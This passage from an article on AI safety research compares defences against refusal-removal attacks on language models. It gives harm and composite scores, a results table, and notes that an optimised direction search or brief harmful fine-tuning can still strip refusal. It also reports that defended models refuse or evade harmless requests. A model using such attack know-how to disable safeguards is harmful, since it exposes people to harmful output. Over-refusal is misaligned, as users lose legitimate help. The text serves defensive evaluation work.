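Quality is the lowest of three shares: the share of answers that are coherent, the share of answers that address the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Retained knowledge is the defended model's MMLU score divided by the original model's, capped at 1.

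Latent adversarial training (LAT) shows why the extra terms matter. It trains a model to behave safely while an optimiser disturbs its activations. The smallest Llama model trained this way had an average harm score of only 0.003, but it accepted 13.2% of harmless requests and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Its composite score was 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087, compared with 0.376 for no defence.

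The table gives averages over the models. The last column counts the models on which a defence had a lower average composite than no defence.

| Defence | Harm | Composite | Composite under the worst attack | Worse than no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
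| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite score. On Gemma 2 2B, only 17% of its answers addressed the question. Truong had already reported a large, though less extreme, loss of ability on a bigger Gemma model.

In the new comparison, harm was higher with ReFAT than with no defence under four of the five attacks. This is much harder to reconcile with the earlier fall in attack success from 53% to 10%. No public code exists for ReFAT, ART or AMRA, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt all three from their papers. Either ReFAT's protection does not carry over to these models and attacks, or the rebuilt version differs from the original in an important way.

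ART's earlier results agree better with the comparison. ART had reduced the success of ablation without coming close to stopping it, and in the comparison it lowered the average harm score under plain ablation from 0.455 to 0.368. The defended models also tended to dodge questions. One of them gave evasive replies, such as saying that it didn't understand, to at least 163 of 500 harmful requests. Asking again produced no harmful answers, so the evasion did protect the model. But the model also evaded harmless requests, as expected from a loss that discourages harmful text without requiring a clear refusal.

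INSEP had drawbacks too. Phi-4 refused about 22% of harmless requests with it, compared with 10% without a defence. Mistral 7B remained fairly vulnerable, with harm scores of 0.231 to 0.373 across the five attacks. When the team left out the supplied openings, which INSEP trains against, ART scored slightly higher on Mistral, but the difference was within normal variation.

The ranking of the other defences depends heavily on their settings. The team tried about 100 versions of each of five defences on Qwen 2.5 7B. The best versions raised AMRA's composite score from 0.416 to 0.743 and circuit breaking's from 0.459 to 0.763. Both still scored below INSEP, which reached 0.864 with its default settings, but by much less than before. The comparison left out DeepRefusal, longer refusals, Mask2Shield and the decoy defence, so it doesn't show whether INSEP is better than those.

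### Attackers that the comparison left out

The attackers' requests largely came from the same collections as INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues repeated the attack on the small Llama model with unrelated requests and got a harm score of 0.033, compared with 0.489 without a defence. This is good evidence that INSEP doesn't depend on the attacker using requests like those in its training data, though the test covered only one model.

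The tests of INSEP did not include an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimisation. One attack searched automatically over versions of the edit, but it still started from a difference of means. A search like the one that found the refusal cones doesn't need the averages to differ, so it could find the hidden direction in the example with (0, 2) and (0, −2). Trying this search on the defended models would be the most useful next experiment. If removing one newly found direction stopped refusal, INSEP would have hidden or moved the signal. If the attacker had to remove several directions, that would be better evidence that INSEP had spread the signal.

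Brugere and colleagues also left harmful fine-tuning out of their main comparison, because it did not distinguish between the defences in one small test. The test used 100 training steps on the Llama model with one billion weights. The harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without a defence, and four of the seven defences did worse than no defence. An attacker who fails to find the refusal direction can therefore still remove refusal by training the model briefly on harmful answers.
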